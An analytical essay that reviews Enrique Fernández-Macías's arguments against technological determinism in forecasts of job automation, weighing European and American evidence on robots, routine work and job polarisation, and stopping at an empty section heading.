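# Enrique Fernández-Macías on technological determinism and the future of work

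## The position and the forecasts it opposes

Enrique Fernández-Macías is an economic sociologist who studies how technology changes work. He earned his doctorate at the University of Salamanca, then worked there and at Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions, in Dublin. He is now at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, in Seville. For about a decade he has argued, mostly with co-authors, against forecasts that new machines will eliminate a large share of jobs. He disputes the numbers, but he objects more to the assumption behind them that technology arrives from outside society and employment simply adjusts.

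That picture is usually called technological determinism, the view that technology by itself fixes social outcomes such as the number and kind of jobs. The label comes from other scholars and does not appear in *Automation, digitisation and platforms*, the Eurofound report in which Fernández-Macías (2018) laid out the approach he still uses. He comes closest to it in a later synthesis of JRC research. *Work in the Digital Era* (Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of technology as "not deterministic", because institutions strongly mediate them. Institutions here are the lasting social rules that coordinate economic life, such as employment law and collective bargaining.

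Determinism can also run the other way, with society determining technology. Aguiar's *Determinismo tecnológico versus determinismo sociológico* discusses both kinds and looks for an alternative to them. Fernández-Macías wants the same middle ground, in which technology and society shape each other. Hardly anyone would disagree with such a general position, so it only becomes interesting when applied to a specific forecast.

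### The forecasts

The best-known forecast came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who asked in *The Future of Employment* which American occupations computers could take over. They used a US government database that describes the work people do in 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. They then chose nine features from the database to represent what computers did badly, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, having original ideas, and persuading or caring for people. To predict the hand labels from these features, they trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that classifies new cases by their similarity to labelled ones, and used it to estimate every occupation's probability of computerisation. They counted occupations above 70% as high risk, and these accounted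 for about 47% of US employment.

This method treats all jobs in an occupation as alike. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to that in a 2016 OECD working paper. Two bookkeepers may do quite different work, one alone with the ledgers and the other on the phone to clients. Using a survey in which workers in 21 OECD countries reported their own tasks, they estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's ratings, then rated individual jobs instead of job titles. The high-risk share was 9%, both on average and in the United States.

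Most of the drop occurs because most jobs include something on the list of things computers did badly. The cut-off also exaggerates the drop, since a job whose estimated risk falls from 72% to 68% leaves the high-risk group even though almost nothing about it has changed. Both figures rest on judgements from 2013 about what computers could do, so neither is an estimate for the AI of 2026.

Frey and Osborne arrived at the 47% by estimating what computers could technically do over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not claim to know how many jobs would actually be lost. Fernández-Macías and colleagues nonetheless list Frey and Osborne's paper among influential studies "predicting an imminent large-scale destruction of employment", a description that fits the public's interpretation of the number better than the paper itself.

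In *Robots, jobs and the future of work* (2021), a column for the online magazine Social Europe, Fernández-Macías and the economists David Klenert and José-Ignacio Antón mainly criticise public commentary that presents computers, robots and AI as "impersonal, pervasive, ineluctable forces". On this view, policy becomes almost fatalistic. Governments can retrain the people whom machines will displace, or pay everyone an income because there will be too little work, but they cannot influence what happens. The three think this distracts attention from nearer causes of bad outcomes in European labour markets, such as deregulation, weaker collective bargaining and the offshoring of manufacturing. The column is too short to do more than list these causes, and each would need its own evidence.

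The OECD went back to the occupations and countries it had considered most at risk in 2012 and found that employment there had grown by 2019, though more slowly than elsewhere. This is evidence against forecasts of imminent mass job loss, but seven years is a short test of a claim about one or two decades. Technology may also have had a modest effect, since slower growth in the exposed occupations is roughly what such an effect would look like.

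Fernández-Macías and colleagues place all this in a much older debate. For two centuries, they write, people have said that machines destroy jobs, degrade work, or free workers for something better. Economists have lately added job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow faster than those in the middle. In the summary of the 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues write that the predictions of mass unemployment, degradation and polarisation have been "consistently disproven". They are more careful, and more convincing, in the introduction, where they accept that degradation may well describe England after the first industrial revolution and that polarisation does describe the United States in the 1990s.

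### From a capable machine to a lost job

The argument against reading job losses off a list of automatable occupations goes in steps, and they are not equally strong.

Employers adopt a technically feasible machine only if they want it, can afford it and are allowed to use it. Fernández-Macías expected in 2018 that for work such as driving and cleaning, regulation, safety worries and the price of labour would soon limit automation more than engineering would. He also uses the electrification of factories to show how slow adoption can be. Steam had forced factories to arrange themselves around one or a few big central engines. Electric motors could be small and placed anywhere, yet factories kept the old layout for years, and engineers argued about it for decades. More recently, in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) has pointed to employers who hesitate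 to let opaque systems organise work. Electric motors did eventually prevail, however, so the argument from slow adoption gives good grounds for distrusting a forecast's dates but weaker grounds for thinking the change will never come.

Adoption, in turn, need not lead to job loss, because machines take over tasks and a job is a bundle of tasks. When banks installed cash machines, tellers' work changed but the occupation survived. Higher productivity can also raise incomes, and with them demand for other work, which is how the economy absorbed the people whom machines displaced from farming. Fernández-Macías's short answer, on his website, is that robots do not destroy jobs, "not in Europe, at least not so far". This argument concerns total employment over the long run and does not rule out losses in particular trades. He calls the short- and medium-term effects of past technological revolutions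 potentially "socially and politically catastrophic", and gives the English working class of the Industrial Revolution as one example.

He also points out that jobs can disappear without automation. If a hundred thousand students watch one professor's recorded course, the demand for teachers may fall even though no machine has taken over the teaching.

Finally, Fernández-Macías argues that institutions shape the result, partly by steering technology itself. In a market economy, the owners of capital make most investment decisions and can push development towards their own interests. A legislature can also ban a technique outright, as some have with kinds of genetic engineering. Institutions also distribute the gains. In his largest example, capitalism and state socialism used similar technologies and a similar division of labour for decades, but distributed the gains very differently.

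That is strong evidence about distribution but much weaker evidence about the number of jobs. In the 2018 report, Fernández-Macías separates four things that technology may affect: tasks and occupations, working conditions, employment conditions such as pay and security, and relations between employers and workers. He calls its influence on the last two indirect and "more indeterminate", but he concedes that it directly influences tasks and occupations, which are what Frey and Osborne were rating.

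At one point Fernández-Macías reasons as the forecasters do. He suggests that because machines had already taken over much routine work, the next advances would affect non-routine manual work at the bottom of the skills range and non-routine intellectual work at the top, which might push employment towards the middle. He hedges this, but he is still inferring what jobs there will be from what machines can do. To answer the forecasts on their own terms, he also needs to claim that how employers organise work decides which tasks a machine can take over.

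### The 2018 framework

These arguments share a scheme for describing where a technology acts. Fernández-Macías treats the economy as both a technical process that turns inputs into outputs and a social process that gets people with different interests to cooperate. Technology, the tools and methods of production, belongs to the technical domain, and institutions belong to the social one. The division of labour, meaning how work is split into tasks and allocated to different people, lies between them and belongs partly to each, because it makes production more efficient and also creates bosses, subordinates and professions. In the 2025 report, technology, the division of labour and institutions form three levels, and work organisation (how tasks are arranged and carried out, including how much autonomy workers have) spans the last two.

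Fernández-Macías argues that digital technology changes work along three "vectors". Automation replaces human labour with machines in particular tasks. Digitisation is the growing use of digital tools in work that people still do. Platformisation is the use of digital platforms to coordinate, monitor and manage work, in ordinary workplaces as well as the gig economy. In 2018 he called this third vector "coordination by platforms" and was thinking mainly of companies like Uber; the category later expanded to include offices and warehouses.

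Suppose a bank introduces online payments. At the level of technology, a paper slip becomes a data entry, and software checks it against the account. At the level of the division of labour, counter staff no longer key in transfers. Some of that task goes to the software and some to the customer, who now types in the account number at home, unpaid. The 2021 Social Europe column makes this point about online banking and does not call it automation. Staff still handle failed payments, suspected fraud and customers who cannot manage the app. The bank might leave this work with the branch clerks and give them more discretion. Or it might close the branch and move the work to a call centre, where software assigns and times the calls.

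The payment software does not determine which of those two happens. At the level of institutions, dismissal law affects the cost of closing the branch, and a collective agreement may guarantee retraining or limit the monitoring of calls. So two banks could buy the same system and end up with different numbers of clerks doing different work. The technology still limits the choice, since nobody at either bank keys in transfers any more.

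### Does the theory of history let determinism back in?

Fernández-Macías places the digital revolution in a theory of technological cycles developed by Chris Freeman and Carlota Pérez, economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, who saw capitalism as moving in bursts of innovation. In their account, a technology with very wide uses appears every half-century or so and starts a cycle. During installation, which lasts about three decades, new industries grow fast at the margins, investors pour money in, inequality widens and a bubble bursts. During deployment, which lasts about another three decades, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Then its possibilities run out and growth stagnates until the next revolution. Fernández-Macías counts five revolutions: the first Industrial Revolution from about 1771, steam and railways from 1829, steel and electricity from 1875,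 oil, cars and mass production from 1908, and the microprocessor from the early 1970s.

Fernández-Macías reconciles his sixty-year timetable with his argument against determinism by applying the timetable only to the disruption and leaving open how societies resolve it. Each revolution strains institutions that an earlier economy produced, and some kind of political crisis is likely. He calls the outcome "indeterminate": societies may rebuild their institutions well or badly, or leave them largely unchanged. The welfare state that followed mass production was a success, but the technology did not guarantee it.

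This answers the charge of determinism about outcomes, but some determinism about timing remains, and the timing looks less certain than he and his co-authors allow. In *The Real Digital Revolution At Work*, a Social Europe column of October 2025, they write that the bubble at the turn of the millennium came "precisely as the model predicted". But in 2018 he dated the turning point to 2001, "perhaps extending" to the crash of 2008, and said that deployment should be starting about then. Seven years later, he and his co-authors wrote that deployment had been running for the past twenty years and was nearing its end. With five cases and such flexible dates, the model is hard to disprove.

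It matters whether AI is a late product of the digital revolution or the start of something new, because the case against the forecasts relies on history. Fernández-Macías says explicitly that history can help if the current round of automation "is not fundamentally different" from earlier ones. He and his colleagues give reasons for both views of AI. In the 2018 report he also allows for an exception, writing that algorithms able to do anything a human can do could make human labour unnecessary.

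### The 2026 restatement

The framework returned in May 2026 with its emphasis changed. Fernández-Macías (2026), in *Data, algorithms and platforms*, keeps the long waves and the three vectors, but automation has dropped out of the title. The 2018 report described four attributes of the digital economy: flexible production, available information, copies that cost nothing, and networks that gain value as they grow. He now names three. Usable information is overabundant, control by algorithm allows a flexibility that the centre directs, and platforms organise more and more economic activity. He thinks AI is intensifying all of them. (A month earlier Eurofound (2026) had published its own update for AI, with augmentation as a fourth vector.)

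In the paper, Fernández-Macías also acknowledges that technology has changed work. Drawing on nearly a decade of JRC studies, he concludes that the digital revolution has mainly changed how employers coordinate and control work, and has had much less effect on the number of jobs. Automation has had small and generally positive effects on employment. Digitisation has made work more intense and reduced workers' autonomy. Platformisation is spreading from the gig economy into regular workplaces, and AI will probably speed it up. He argues that institutions have not adapted to these changes.

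Fernández-Macías does not think technology is harmless, or even neutral. His findings on control count somewhat against the "not deterministic" claim. If institutions decided most of what happens, one would expect the loss of autonomy to be bad in some countries and mild or absent in others. But he and his colleagues report that more intense work has consistently accompanied digitisation, and they warn that the risks of platformisation remain even where labour market institutions are strong.

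## How work organisation affects what can be automated

Frey and Osborne rated occupations by what the people in them do. The Joint Research Centre's *The Changing Nature of Work and Skills in the Digital Age* (2019) contains the fullest statement of the objection that how employers organise the work also matters. Ignacio González Vázquez and six colleagues edited this report for policymakers. Fernández-Macías is one of 22 other contributors, so any given sentence may not be his, but the argument about work organisation relies heavily on data and papers he co-wrote.

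The report's first chapter begins under the heading "Automation will disrupt millions of jobs in the EU", and the authors accept that even conservative estimates put millions of European jobs at high risk. Unlike the forecasters, they think two people with the same job title can face quite different risks because their employers have organised the work differently.

### Content, methods and tools

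To test that idea, researchers need a description of jobs that separates what people do from how they do it. Fernández-Macías and Bisello, then both at Eurofound, proposed one in *Measuring the Content and Methods of Work* (2017). Task content is what a worker does, which can be physical (such as lifting), intellectual (such as calculating and gathering information) or social (such as serving, selling and teaching). Methods are the ways of organising that work, which the scheme describes by autonomy, teamwork, repetitiveness and standardisation. Tools are the machines and computers people use, which early versions of the scheme treated as part of methods.

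In their framework, Fernández-Macías and Bisello classify routine as a method of work, whereas economists who study automation usually treat it as a type of task, one that computers can take over because programmers can write rules for it. Answering a customer's question is a social task whether the employee improvises or reads from a script, but only the script makes it routine. Earlier research took "a narrowly technical perspective of the production process", according to a VoxEU column on the framework. Fernández-Macías and Bisello's *A Taxonomy of Tasks for Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on Work* (2020) takes a broader view by drawing on labour process theory, a tradition associated with Harry Braverman's work of the 1970s on how managers control labour.

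To measure all this, they combined a European survey of working conditions, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills and the US government's occupational database into more than 30 indicators, with a score for each occupation in each sector. The indicators are therefore a patchwork, based partly on American data. Bisello, Fana and colleagues (2021), who used the taxonomy in a later European database, still saw a need for a dedicated European survey of tasks.

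### One occupation, two workplaces

According to the 2019 report, machines cope best with work that is repetitive, predictable and divided into separate units. In many jobs, however, workers deal with uncertainty, use their own ideas and coordinate with colleagues, all of which the authors thought was beyond the AI of 2019. Employers therefore make a job easier to automate when they break it into predictable pieces, and harder when they leave workers discretion. The executive summary makes a stronger claim: "Human-centred work organisation is the ultimate barrier to job automation."

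That sentence overstates the role of organisation. The paper names creativity, autonomy and sociability as the human attributes behind the barrier. Fernández-Macías and Bisello's own scheme classes creativity and social tasks as content, and only autonomy as a method. If a nurse is hard to replace because the job is caring for people, the barrier is the kind of work, which is roughly what Frey and Osborne were trying to rate.

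The report's best example compares two groups of sales workers whose tasks are nearly the same. Sales workers are among the ten occupations with the highest estimated risk of automation, although their work involves a lot of contact with people and usually little routine. The Joint Research Centre authors compare those who work in shops with those who sell property, using indices from 0 to 1. Both groups score 0.61 on serving customers, and they score 0.60 and 0.66 on selling. Their methods differ much more, with teamwork at 0.39 in retail and 0.97 in real estate, and standardisation at 0.45 and 0.05. The authors conclude that property sellers may be less exposed to automation.

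The difference in methods looks large, but the conclusion about automation is an inference, because nobody checked whether shops had automated more selling than estate agencies. Property sellers also appear to have slightly less autonomy than shop workers (about 0.44 against 0.53), which counts against the conclusion, and the authors leave autonomy out of their comparison. Values as extreme as 0.97 and 0.05 might come from a small number of survey responses.

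The property seller's job is also not necessarily safe from automation, because a job with low standardisation in one survey may be more standardised ten years later. The same chapter lists professionals in real estate and business activities among the workers whose jobs have become more computerised and more standardised, with less direct social contact. These professionals are not the same people as the sales workers, but they work in the same part of the economy.

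The wider comparison uses three scatter plots to show the average automation risk of 38 occupations against their levels of routine, autonomy and teamwork. The authors use the plots to argue that automation becomes "far more possible" when work is discrete, standardised and predictable.

The risk scores, however, are forecasts. They come from *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), an OECD paper that started from Frey and Osborne's expert assessment and used the Survey of Adult Skills to estimate the risk for individual jobs. A job with a lot of the work that those experts thought machines did badly gets a low risk score, and it probably also scores low on routine. The organisational indices come from a dataset that draws partly on the same survey. So the plots mostly show that two descriptions of jobs match. Using the forecasters' risk scores as evidence for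 what they left out is also a little awkward.

A proper test would follow workplaces that employ people in the same occupation but organise their work differently, to see which ones automate. The chapter has no such test. Its closest thing to observed evidence on AI is a British survey of organisations that had introduced it, in which about 40% reported job losses, 48% reported none, and 43% said they had created jobs. The chapter does not break those answers down by how the organisations arranged their work.

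### Comparing countries and regions

If work organisation affects what can be automated, the same occupation should be easier to automate in some countries than in others. The Joint Research Centre authors give the textile and leather industry as an example. They write that, excluding managers, professionals and technicians, less than 50% of the industry's occupations in France could be automated by 2030, compared with nearly 78% in Poland.

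*Technology scenario* (Lewney, Alexandri and Storrie, 2019) modelled what radical automation might do to employment by 2030. For EU countries, it used forecasts of how many people each manufacturing industry would employ in each occupation, and took the occupation as a proxy for how routine the tasks would be. It therefore treated a sewing-machine operator's work as equally routine in France and Poland. A gap between the two countries would reflect the mix of occupations in each country's industry rather than how French and Polish employers organise work within the same occupation.

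Lewney and colleagues' results are also gloomier than their use in the 2019 report might suggest. In their scenarios, the EU has 10% to 16% fewer jobs in 2030 than it would without faster automation, and the jobs automation creates do not make up for the loss by then. They concede that readers could view the exercise as "highly speculative". When they model shorter working hours at the same pay, the losses are smaller, so policy could make some difference even in this forecast.

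*Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) provides better evidence on countries, using worker surveys from 47 countries at very different levels of development. The same occupation involves different work in different places. In high-skilled occupations, work is less routine in richer countries, but the surveys show no such pattern in middle- and low-skilled ones. The paper relates the differences to computer use, education, literacy and countries' places in global supply chains. This supports the claim that a job title is a poor guide to what someone does all day. It gives less support to the idea that employers are free to choose how to organise work, since computer use is associated with the differences.

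The report's last chapter examines the jobs that regions actually gained and lost. The JRC and Eurofound studied 130 regions in nine countries (Belgium, Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the UK) between 2002 and 2017. They defined a job as an occupation in a particular sector, ranked jobs by average pay across the nine countries, and divided them into three equal groups. They then measured how each region's share of low-, middle- and high-paid jobs changed relative to the nine-country average.

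No single pattern prevailed across the regions. Jobs polarised in about a third of them, including most of those in France, Sweden and the UK, largely because high- and low-paid service jobs replaced middle-paid manufacturing jobs. In nearly all Polish regions, employment shifted towards better-paid jobs as people left farming. In Warsaw, the high-paid share rose from 33% to 43% while the low-paid share fell from 43% to about 30%. By contrast, the high-paid share fell in many regions of Germany and Italy. In a few regions, mostly in Czechia, Germany and Italy, middle-paid jobs grew most.

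The authors argue that if technology were the only or main force at work, polarisation should have appeared in every EU country. They cite national figures showing that only a few countries polarised strongly and that the most common pattern was job upgrading, with better jobs growing faster than worse ones.

The regional study is a weaker test of that argument, because it measures each region against the average of all regions. If every region had polarised at the same pace, the study would have shown no change in any of them. Across the nine countries, high- and middle-paid jobs grew faster than low-paid ones, so a region that "downgraded" may have improved, but more slowly than the rest.

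The differences between regions still count against a crude determinism in which one technology has one effect. But the study does not measure work organisation. Regions also began with different industries, and a fall in farm work can explain much of what happened in Poland without reference to employers' choices.

### Fewer routine jobs, more routine work

Bisello, Peruffo and colleagues (2019), including Fernández-Macías, used surveys from 1995 to 2015 in which European workers described their own jobs. They wanted to know whether the average level of routine changed because the mix of jobs changed or because the jobs themselves did.

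Work in a country can become more routine on average even as the share of workers in routine jobs falls, if the work within other jobs becomes more routine. Suppose half of a country's workers are clerks with a routine score of 80 and half are professionals with a score of 20, so the average is 50. If the clerks' share falls to 40%, the average drops to 44. But if the professionals' score also doubles to 40, the average rises to 56.

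Something similar happened in Europe. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* gives figures for the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. Repetitiveness covers repeated hand or arm movements, short repeated tasks and monotony. Standardisation covers numerical targets and precise quality standards. Both are scored from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points each changed between 1995 and 2015.

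| | Effect of the changing mix of jobs | Total change that workers reported | Implied change within jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | −1.5 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Standardisation | −1.0 | +5.8 | +6.8 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that the two effects add up. The shift away from routine jobs was small but appeared in all 15 countries. The rise in reported routine was larger and appeared in most of them. Managers, professionals and clerical workers reported some of the biggest increases, and earlier research had considered many of their occupations relatively safe from automation.

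Bisello and colleagues found a similar contradiction in social tasks. Jobs with a lot of social content grew faster than others, yet people did less social work within their jobs. In finance, for example, staff from clerks to technicians used computers more, dealt directly with people less often and followed more standard procedures. If social tasks protect jobs from automation, jobs were losing some of that protection.

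Fernández-Macías, Bisello and colleagues (2023) later published the finding in a sociology and economics journal, in *Routinization of work processes, de-routinization of job structures*. They confirm the opposite trends but are careful about the cause, writing only that the results "seem also related" to growing computer use.

The caution is sensible because the main chart on this point in the 2019 report compares nine broad occupational groups. It plots their average computer use over the two decades, rather than the growth in that use, against the change in standardisation. Managers and professionals used computers a lot and their work became more standardised, but it was also changing in many other ways. The Eurofound article mentions subcontracting, global supply chains, performance benchmarking and quality management, any of which could give an office worker more targets to meet.

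The 47-country study, however, links computer use to less routine work. Both results can be true. At any one time, people with computers may have less routine jobs than people without them, even while the spread of computers makes office jobs more routine than they used to be. The studies also measure routine differently. Still, anyone who claims without qualification that computers make work routine has to explain why workers who use them tend to do less routine work.

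The measure of standardisation also has a problem. A doctor who must see a set number of patients and meet precise quality standards will score high on it, but that does not make diagnosis any easier to automate. Managers can use targets to measure the results of work while leaving workers just as free to decide how to do it, or just as puzzled about how. Repetitiveness rose less than standardisation, but its rise is more direct evidence that work was becoming easier to automate.

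### Organisation as a delay

Even with those reservations, the paradox is a problem for the idea of an ultimate barrier. Employers can standardise a varied job and then automate it. The Joint Research Centre paper itself says that standardisation "may pave the way" for automation, and the Eurofound article points out that Taylorism and bureaucratic management standardised work before earlier waves of automation. Where employers can reorganise work cheaply, its present organisation may only delay automation.

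How far this undermines the case against determinism depends on why work is becoming more standardised. Milasi (2019), one of the report's editors, described the process in conference slides as an "indirect effect of technological change". If that is right, technology acts partly through work organisation, and the forecasters' main mistake was to leave out this step. If standardisation comes more from subcontracting and management fashion, employers have a choice, and workers or governments may be able to influence that choice. The surveys do not separate these explanations well enough to choose between them.

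The Eurofound article warns that if the tasks in a job can change, today's tasks are a weak basis for predicting which jobs are at risk. This is a good reason to distrust lists of threatened occupations, but it applies equally to lists of safe ones and to the claim that property sellers are safer than shop workers.

Standardisation may also become less necessary. The 2019 paper allows that AI could differ from earlier technology because machine learning can handle some tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising patterns. Employers do not need to standardise work first for such a machine, or at least not as much. The paper notes that it has no empirical evidence yet on whether AI will differ in this way, and its account of what machines cannot do describes the systems of 2019.

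## Robots, occupations and institutions in Europe

Researchers can test whether industrial robots destroy jobs using past data instead of forecasts, because European factories have used robots for decades and the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade association, counts them. The robots in its statistics are reprogrammable machines, mostly arms fixed in one place, that weld, mould or move objects. If robots destroyed jobs on a large scale, the industries and regions that installed the most should have lost employment compared with the rest.

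### Where the robots are

Fernández-Macías, Klenert and Antón (2021), in *Not so disruptive yet?*, argue that these robots are only the latest version of machinery that factories have long used. Few workers are near one. In their Social Europe column, the three authors report that three sub-sectors (automobiles, rubber and plastic, and metal products) had three quarters of the robots in manufacturing. In 2017 the German vehicle industry had 27% of Europe's robots, although it accounts for less than 1% of European employment. Even in Germany, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, only 1.55% of all plants and 8.22% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018.

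Fernández-Macías, Klenert and Antón conclude that robots cannot have done much to European employment as a whole. That seems right, but robots are used in so few places that they could eliminate many jobs there and barely change the total, which limits what any study of robots can prove. The three also write that industrial automation probably had its biggest impact generations ago, when it helped to change employment in farming and manufacturing. So they accept that automation can transform the job structure, and deny only that recent robots have done so.

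### The European estimates

The main European study is *Do robots really destroy jobs?* by Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón (2023). In the 2020 version, which they summarised for VoxEU, they combined the federation's robot counts with the EU Labour Force Survey for 14 countries and 14 groups of industries from 1995 to 2015. For each country, sector and year, they estimated an equation of this form:

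employment = β₁ + β₂ × robots + β₃ × controls + error

The coefficient β₂ measures the difference in employment associated with more robots. The controls include capital per worker and the share of that capital made up of computers and communications equipment. The researchers also used fixed effects to remove permanent differences between sectors, such as the large size of German car making, and shocks that hit every sector in the same year. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.3% more employment, give or take 0.2. They found no sign that robots had reduced low-skilled employment.

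Estimates of how robots affect employment can depend on which year's workforce is used to calculate robots per 1,000 workers. Klenert and his co-authors used the workforce of 1995. Suppose a sector has 100 robots and 10,000 workers, or 10 robots per 1,000. If it sheds 2,000 workers for an unrelated reason, its density on the current workforce rises to 12.5 with no new robots, and robot density appears to be linked to job losses. Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, divides by the current workforce in a study of 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019, and links robot density to lower employment in routine-intensive activities. This measure may have produced part of that result.

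The positive estimate could also miss job losses caused by robots. Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Marschinski (2020), in a policy brief on the study, report that the correlation turns negative only if the equation leaves out the general trend over time. They have a good reason to include it, since manufacturing was losing jobs long before most of the robots were installed. But robots also spread through many countries in the same years, and if they reduced employment everywhere by a similar amount, the year effects that control for the trend would absorb that loss. The estimate would then only compare sectors that adopted more robots with sectors that adopted fewer.

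The comparison also doesn't show that robots created the jobs. A car maker with many orders hires workers and buys robots, so both can increase without one causing the other. Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón acknowledge this and add that they found no convincing instrumental variable, meaning something that affects robot purchases and affects employment only through them. They make no causal claim and warn against applying the result to the future.

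In a companion study of regions, *The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe*, Antón, Klenert, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2020) used each region's initial mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had gained. In most versions of their model, robots had a small negative effect on employment from 1995 to 2005 and a positive one from 2005 to 2015. The size and even the sign of the effect depended on the specification, and the researchers called the overall impact "small and ambiguous".

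That is more cautious than Fernández-Macías's current statement on his website that the evidence "consistently points in the same direction", with no significant negative effect. The findings on pay were also later presented less cautiously. Antón and colleagues reported some evidence that robots had mildly polarised employment in the first decade, although in other versions of the model robots favoured middle-paid jobs over the full period. In the 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues cite the later published version for the claim that robots produced no polarisation between 1995 and 2015, though they advise caution about the separate decades.

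### The American estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that robots had reduced employment in the United States. They compared commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries its people had worked in before robots spread. A zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed because car makers generally installed many robots.

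American firms might also have bought robots in response to some American problem, such as worsening labour relations, that was reducing employment anyway. To filter this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the US in adopting them. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been following different trends between 1970 and 1990, and that the car industry alone did not explain the result.

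One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared because local people had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a smaller national loss of 0.2 points, or about 400,000 jobs, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. They advise more caution about this figure than about the local one because it relies on a model of how the zones trade with each other.

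In their Social Europe column, Fernández-Macías, Klenert and Antón reply that effects in this literature are so small that it is hard to tell whether they are positive or negative. This description fits the European regional results much better than Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate, which is more than four times its standard error and so quite clearly negative. The two sides are closer on the size of the effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the job losses "limited thus far", and estimate that competition from Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

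The difference in periods may also explain the disagreement as much as the difference in continents. Antón and colleagues, using a similar method, found a negative effect in Europe for 1995 to 2005, which falls within the American study's period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their own analysis to 2014, their estimated effect on employment shrank by 40%, though their estimated effect on wages grew. Nobody has shown that European institutions explain the rest of the gap.

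### Losses within a stable total

A null result for an industry can mean that nothing happened or that gains and losses cancelled out. If a car plant dismisses 60 welders and hires 70 technicians and logistics staff, a study of the industry's headcount would show a gain of ten jobs. The dismissed welders may never work at the same wage again, but the industry's data do not cover workers who leave the industry.

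Research finds that the effects of robots on employment differ by sector, occupation and region. Antón and colleagues summarise a German study in which robots reduced manufacturing employment but had no effect on total employment, apparently because other sectors made up for the losses. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found the losses concentrated in routine manual and assembly work. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022) studied 144 regions in seven European countries and found that the relationship between robots and jobs varied with how employment adjusted in each region and industry, so a European average is a poor guide to the effect on a town that depends on one plant.

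The Joint Research Centre and the International Labour Organization also carried out case studies of car, clothing and footwear factories in Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Romania and Spain between 2021 and 2023. Employers mostly moved the affected workers to other positions, and the researchers saw no immediate net job losses. But Fernández-Macías and colleagues write that automation "creates the conditions for job losses" over the medium and long term, unless production grows enough to offset them. Those losses would not appear in a case study that ends soon after a machine is installed.

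The best check on the forecasts is the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which compares 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It tests the OECD's own estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk, not Frey and Osborne's 47%. On average, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the other half. Employment did not grow more slowly in countries that had faced a higher overall risk.

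Employment in individual occupations was less predictable. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with about half of their jobs in the high-risk group, yet they were the second-fastest-growing occupation. Other clerical support workers (miscellaneous office staff) shrank by 13.5%. Employment also fell among sales workers and among metal and machinery workers, even though most occupations were growing during the recovery from the financial crisis.

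Even so, the OECD called its risk scores "good predictors" of which occupations would grow more slowly. If work organisation and institutions had mattered far more than technical feasibility, the scores should have predicted very little. But the slower growth could have other causes, including offshoring, and the OECD did not isolate the effect of machines.

The OECD also explains why the losses did not show up in the headline figures. The employment rate of people with little education kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by about four percentage points. Those who remained were increasingly concentrated in the riskiest occupations. Job tenure, adjusted for age, also fell more where the estimated risk was higher, though only by about a month over the seven years for each ten points of risk.

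### Polarisation or upgrading?

Technology could also change which jobs exist without changing how many there are. The economists Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons made the best-known case that this had happened in Europe. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), they grouped occupations in 16 Western European countries by average pay and followed them from 1993 to 2010. The middle group's share of employment fell by about nine percentage points, while the shares of the low-paid and high-paid groups both rose. They attributed this mainly to computers taking over routine tasks and partly to offshoring. They thought routine tasks were most common in middle-paid work, such as clerical jobs and machine operation.

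Fernández-Macías and John Hurley of Eurofound replied in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarisation in Europe* (2017). They built their own measures of what people do at work and found that routine work was more common towards the bottom of the pay scale than in the middle. They also found that patterns of change differed between countries and that polarisation was only one of them.

Part of the dispute is about how to rank jobs. Goos and his co-authors used broad occupations and a single ranking for all the countries. Fernández-Macías and his colleagues usually combine occupation with sector and rank the resulting jobs separately in each country. Suppose machine operators earn middling pay by European standards but are among the lowest paid in one rich country. If their numbers fall there, a common ranking shows a shrinking middle, whereas a national ranking shows a shrinking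 bottom, which counts as upgrading. The national ranking seems better for judging whether a country's own mid-paid jobs are disappearing.

But technology could still have caused the upgrading. If routine work is mostly low-paid, as Fernández-Macías and Hurley found, machines that replace it will shrink the bottom of the job structure and produce the upgrading that Fernández-Macías reports for most of Europe. His evidence undermines one theory of what computers do to jobs, but he needs the differences between countries to show that something other than technology had an effect.

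In the 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues attribute the prevalence of upgrading, in the EU and globally, to the growth of services, particularly public services, and to a lesser extent to more women entering employment. Governments decide how many teachers and nurses to employ, so this is fairly good evidence that politics affects the job structure. It doesn't show how much technology was reducing other work at the same time.

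The same team connects the few cases of polarisation or downgrading to labour market deregulation. In their 2025 column for Social Europe, they date these reforms to the 1990s and early 2000s. The link is plausible, since reforms that make it easier to offer temporary or low-paid jobs should increase their number. But the team describes a correlation across a few countries, which may also have differed in migration, trade or the growth of private services. A government may also deregulate because its labour market is already doing badly.

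### The AIM-WORK survey

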